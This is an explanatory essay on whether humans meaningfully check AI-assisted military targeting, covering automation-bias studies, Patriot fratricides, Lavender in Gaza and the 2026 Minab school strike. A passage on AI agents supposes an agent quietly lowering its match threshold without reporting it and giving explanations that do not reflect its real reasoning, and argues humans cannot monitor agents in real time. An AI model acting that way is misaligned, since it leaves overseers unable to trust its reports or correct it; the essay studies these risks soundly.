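Every human judgement standard assumes that the person with formal authority over an attack actually decides whether it goes ahead. The paperwork will show a human decision even if the officer clicked "approve" without thinking. Psychologists have tested how well people supervise machines, and accidents and wars have provided stronger evidence. People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but how many depends on the time they have, what the screen shows them and whether anyone has trained them to disagree.

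### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. An officer might approve a strike on what the software labels an "armoured vehicle" even though the video shows a row of passenger windows. The bias also includes failing to look for information, so an officer might never search the area for civilians because the software displayed no warning about them.

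People can also distrust a machine too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A crew that switches off an accurate missile alarm after two false alerts may die in the next attack. Armed forces therefore need people who rely on software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which general scepticism will not achieve.

Wood and colleagues list a related risk called action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. According to The Cove, the analyst Peter Layton has argued that targeting software encourages both biases, because it is skewed towards whatever it can count and towards easy targets over hard ones. An officer with a list of 40 ready targets may feel that the job is to work through it.

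### What experiments have measured

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published one of the largest experiments on this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer.

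Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. A one-day introductory course might therefore move a sceptical officer into the group most prone to automation bias, but the study cannot show this because it measured what participants already knew rather than assigning knowledge at random.

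Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a starker situation the same year, in two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants played a drone operator, decided whether to fire at a target they had seen briefly, and then heard a robot's opinion. The researchers warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants still changed their minds more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

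Experts can also be misled by machine advice. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for those who received sound advice. Because no group worked without the model, part of that gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. Still, the doctors had the knowledge to spot the mistakes and often did not use it.

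Studies of military personnel have mostly measured attitudes. In Paul Lushenko's surveys of American officers, for instance, trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on technical limits, expected effectiveness and outside oversight. An officer who describes sensible conditions for trusting a system may still fail to notice, when tired, that it has proposed the wrong target.

None of these experiments reproduces combat. Participants face no danger, work alone and are usually new to the task. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that soldiers contend with, including injuries, bad weather, fading concentration and the loss of a team leader. People on a real targeting staff also have lawyers, colleagues and procedures that could catch errors a lone volunteer would miss.

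Error rates differ too. Holbrook's robot was wrong half the time, so an attentive participant could have learned to ignore it. Users have good reason to trust software that is right 95 times out of 100, and they may stop checking before it makes a wrong proposal. The experiments show that automation bias is common and can be large, but they can't show how often staff in an army headquarters would catch a wrong proposal.

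### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had not covered how to recognise a false alarm.

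On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew meant only to ready their launchers against an apparent missile, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later criticised how heavily the Patriot relied on automatic operation and noted that its operators had learned to trust the software. The Patriot's designers had expected mass missile attacks, but in Iraq the system engaged only nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a rare misclassification was therefore likely to involve a friendly aircraft.

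A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because a person approved the shot. The crew that fired had formal authority over the decision and a minute to make it, but their only information about the track came from the system that had misidentified it.

### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

The best-known allegations about rushed approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a proposed target before approving it. He also reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong.

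Israel's armed forces maintain that Lavender only aids human analysis and dismissed the report's figures as "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. No independent body has checked the review times or the error rate against Israeli records. Nobody disputes that Israel used the software, but the military disputes the report's account of how carefully analysts checked its results.

A force could settle much of this question by keeping records. Software can log when an officer opened a file, what evidence the officer looked at and how long passed before approval. The Cove makes a similar point about Israel's position, that even an adequate procedure is hard to defend if outsiders cannot examine it.

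### The school in Minab

AI-assisted targeting was much faster in the 2026 war with Iran. With help from the Maven Smart System, American and Israeli forces went from just over 1,000 targets on the first day to 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab was hit on the first day, 28 February.

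A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. A preliminary American military inquiry also found that American forces had carried out the attack, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings.

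The mistake began years before the war, with people and an outdated database. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019. But the military's systems did not share information properly and the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The main targeting database still listed the site as military.

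Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound was a "deliberate target", one that staff select well in advance, and had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades. They also said that reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike, and that AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets.

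Bloomberg's later investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary, people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

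These accounts can be reconciled. A site could have the wrong label on an old list, and software could then move it onto the target list for the first day. In that case, the error came from the old list, and Maven helped the outdated record reach a missile crew quickly.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, staff accepted the software's proposals but disregarded its warnings. Pressure to strike quickly explains both, whereas automation bias explains only why they accepted the proposals.

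| Claim about Minab | Basis | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| An American strike hit the school | UN mission; preliminary military finding | Strong, though the government has not formally accepted blame |
| Records still listed a military site | Officials speaking to several news organisations | Consistent, but no official report is public |
| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the internal review | Reported, not confirmed |
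| Staff trusted Maven too much | The same people | Their assessment |
| Staff ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources | Reported, not confirmed |
| Claude chose the school | General reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day | No public evidence links it to this target |
| Software launched the attack by itself | None | Contradicted by the available accounts |

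The retired general David Petraeus said in October that, in his opinion, a person had made the final decision. Egypt Independent reports that the inquiry's results reached Central Command in April and that officials then wanted to examine failures going back years. As of late October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. It is unconfirmed whether it has published the findings since.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Neither conclusion depends on whether software was involved. A commander has the same duty to verify a target whether an analyst or a program proposed it.

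### What speed does to a review

A human check can be real and still let many mistakes through. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong, meaning that an attack would hit something other than a lawful target. Reviewers who catch 40% of these errors stop 20 and approve the other 30.

In practice the catch rate depends partly on time. The rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the effect, and no experiment has measured them.

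| Time per target | Assumed catch rate | Wrong targets approved | Reviewers needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10% | 45 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 40% | 30 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 20 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 63 |

The last column suggests that enough staff could carefully review a large number of targets, though people often talk as if this were impossible. Giving each of 1,000 targets half an hour would take 63 trained people, which a large headquarters could find if its commanders thought the work important enough. Extra staff help less when a target will move within minutes, because the review still has to finish before the target leaves.

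A second reviewer helps only if the two can make different mistakes. If each independently caught 40% of the errors, the number of wrong targets approved would fall from 30 with one reviewer to 18 with two. If both relied on the same outdated database, the second might catch nothing that the first had missed. At Minab, any reviewer who looked only at the official record would have found nothing wrong with it.

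Better software may not reduce deaths if it proposes more targets than staff have time to check carefully. Suppose an older process handled 100 targets, 5% of them wrong, and careful staff caught 80% of the errors. One wrong target would get through. Now suppose a newer system proposed 1,000 targets, only 1% of them wrong, but left staff time to catch just 40% of the errors. Six wrong targets would get through, even though they would make up a smaller share of those approved.

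Reviewers can also be too suspicious. If they wrongly rejected 10% of the 950 sound proposals, 95 lawful targets would escape, possibly including launchers about to fire on a city. A commander who measures only speed will push reviewers to approve too much, and one who measures only civilian harm could push them to reject too much.

It is hard to say whether 5% is realistic. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures can't be used directly in the calculation because they measure object recognition, which is only one step towards a proposed target. They are also old by the standards of computer vision.

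### When judgement moves to earlier stages

Reviewers can check only what reaches them. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents will make this problem much worse. An agent here is a language model that breaks a goal into steps, uses sensors and other software to carry them out, looks at the results and tries again until it reaches the goal.

The argument concerns data fusion, which combines reports from drones, radars, intercepted calls and patrols into a single account. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol describes "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number. Somebody has to decide which source to believe and whether the discrepancy matters. Older software follows rules its designers set in advance, such as showing the reading with the highest confidence. An agent can interpret the conflict itself,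 send another drone to look, or conclude that the existing reports are enough.

Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this work: they take the initiative, interpret messy information, set their own sub-goals and remember earlier events. Each feature also takes a decision away from a person. An agent that remembers how tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle might accept a less certain match next time, without reporting that it had lowered its threshold. An officer sees the proposal only after the agent has decided which evidence counts.

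Davidovic argues that even when an officer makes the final decision, human judgement counts only if it helps to explain why one target was hit and not another. Approving an agent's summary usually fails that test. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police passed on the evidence of guilt but left out a video that confirmed the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's selection of evidence explains the charge.

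Davidovic also argues that judgement during design and testing would not be enough, because an agent can rewrite its plan so often that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's would explain a particular attack. People could not monitor the agent as it works either, in Davidovic's view, because no person could follow so many steps in real time. The monitor would need to be another AI, and somebody would then have to check that AI's interpretations.

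The comparison with the prosecutor is convincing for officers who see only a summary. It is weaker for officers who can open the original video and see what the agent set aside, and who have time to do both. It also applies to commanders who rely on people instead of agents, which Davidovic may not intend, because commanders have always depended on what others chose to pass up to them. At Minab, the decisive judgement did not require an agent and happened years earlier, when a note about a school failed to reach a database.

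Armed forces also delegate a great deal on purpose. Under mission command, a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out the details. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this model to machines and replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", arguing that detailed control suits only machines with little autonomy. But a commander can ask a lieutenant why a report left something out, and discipline the lieutenant for carelessness. An agent can also give an explanation when asked, though it may not describe what actually drove the agent's choice. Delegating to an agent therefore requires more evidence in advance about how it behaves.

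It is uncertain how far this has already happened. Davidovic uses Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform, as an example of the work involved but found no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, however, calls for agents to support work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic thinks that some of these uses cannot be justified under current conditions but regards a ban as unrealistic because industry and armed forces have already adopted the technology. Governments have, however, restricted widely used technologies before. The more practical proposals are to test agents together with their human teams, to limit how far human judgement may be from the result, and to enforce some rules outside the language model. For example, ordinary code could force the software to stop and ask a person whenever two sources disagree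 about whether a building is in civilian use. An agent could not reinterpret that rule as it could an instruction written in English.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes than tired people?

Human judgement without AI is not a safe baseline. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two American soldiers.

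Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions might have changed the outcome, and it would not have been tired or afraid. But Ramos wants such systems to inform a person and opposes letting them decide in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Autonomy is more promising on the open ocean and at high altitude, where there are fewer civilians and less clutter.

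Albergotti makes a similar case about Minab. Software that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the walls and entrances, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Self-driving cars can have fewer serious accidents than human drivers and still cause public outrage when they fail. The comparison with targeting software is only partly fair, because an enemy will try to make the software fail, while a car's passengers all want to arrive safely.

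There is little public evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm in practice. The monitoring group Airwars analysed the early use of Maven's image recognition in Somalia for *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The analysis cannot isolate Maven's effect, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, before Maven arrived there that December. Even so, the finding puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the technology has already saved civilians.

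Shabibi also describes a 2019 case in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Such a detection is useful, but it does not show who is inside the vehicle. According to the survivor, Barakat, the attack killed two friends and destroyed Barakat's right arm as they drove home from work at an olive press. The American military rejected the claim of civilian harm and has not released the results of a second review.

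Whether people exercise real judgement depends largely on what the machine is used for. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which adds to the reviewers' work. Forces could use the same technology to look for reasons not to strike, by searching for schools, checking the age of each record and comparing images. This would give reviewers information they could use to judge each proposed target.

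### What training, screens and time limits can do

After Minab, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes that let Maven reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Staff also use more public information and must do more to update planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so somebody has to fix the records there.

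More alerts may do little if CNN's sources are right that staff ignored the earlier ones. A stronger design would block any target whose record was older than a set limit until a named person had rechecked it. Commanders could keep an emergency override if the system recorded who used it and why.

Reviewers who see the software's recommendation before the images may look for evidence that supports it. They could instead examine the images and record their own view before seeing the recommendation. This takes longer, but it produces two separate judgements and shows how often they differ.

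Procedures can make reviewers slow down at the right points. The Cove suggests that an operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and any doubts about the data. The commander would acknowledge each item before authorising a strike. A legal adviser would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". That question would have been useful at Minab if somebody had looked beyond the official database to answer it.

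Training should include practice at catching mistakes. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray feed. A headquarters could similarly plant wrong targets in exercises and measure what share its staff catch, and how that share changes when they have two minutes instead of ten. The directive already requires training and a readable interface for weapons, but not for software that only proposes targets.

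Organisations can also teach crews when not to use automatic mode. In 2024 the research centre CSET compared the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system. It found that the Navy kept its operators more closely involved and was more cautious about automation, while the Army relied more on the Patriot's automatic mode. Because the technology was broadly similar, the difference came largely from doctrine and training.

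Time limits are the hardest to get right. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Forces could set a minimum review time for planned targets, such as a building that has stood in the same place for years, but not for a crew that has seconds to stop an incoming missile. They could also cap the number of planned targets that one person may approve in an hour. A bored reviewer could still wait out the minimum time without thinking, so planted errors would remain the better test of whether reviewers are paying attention.
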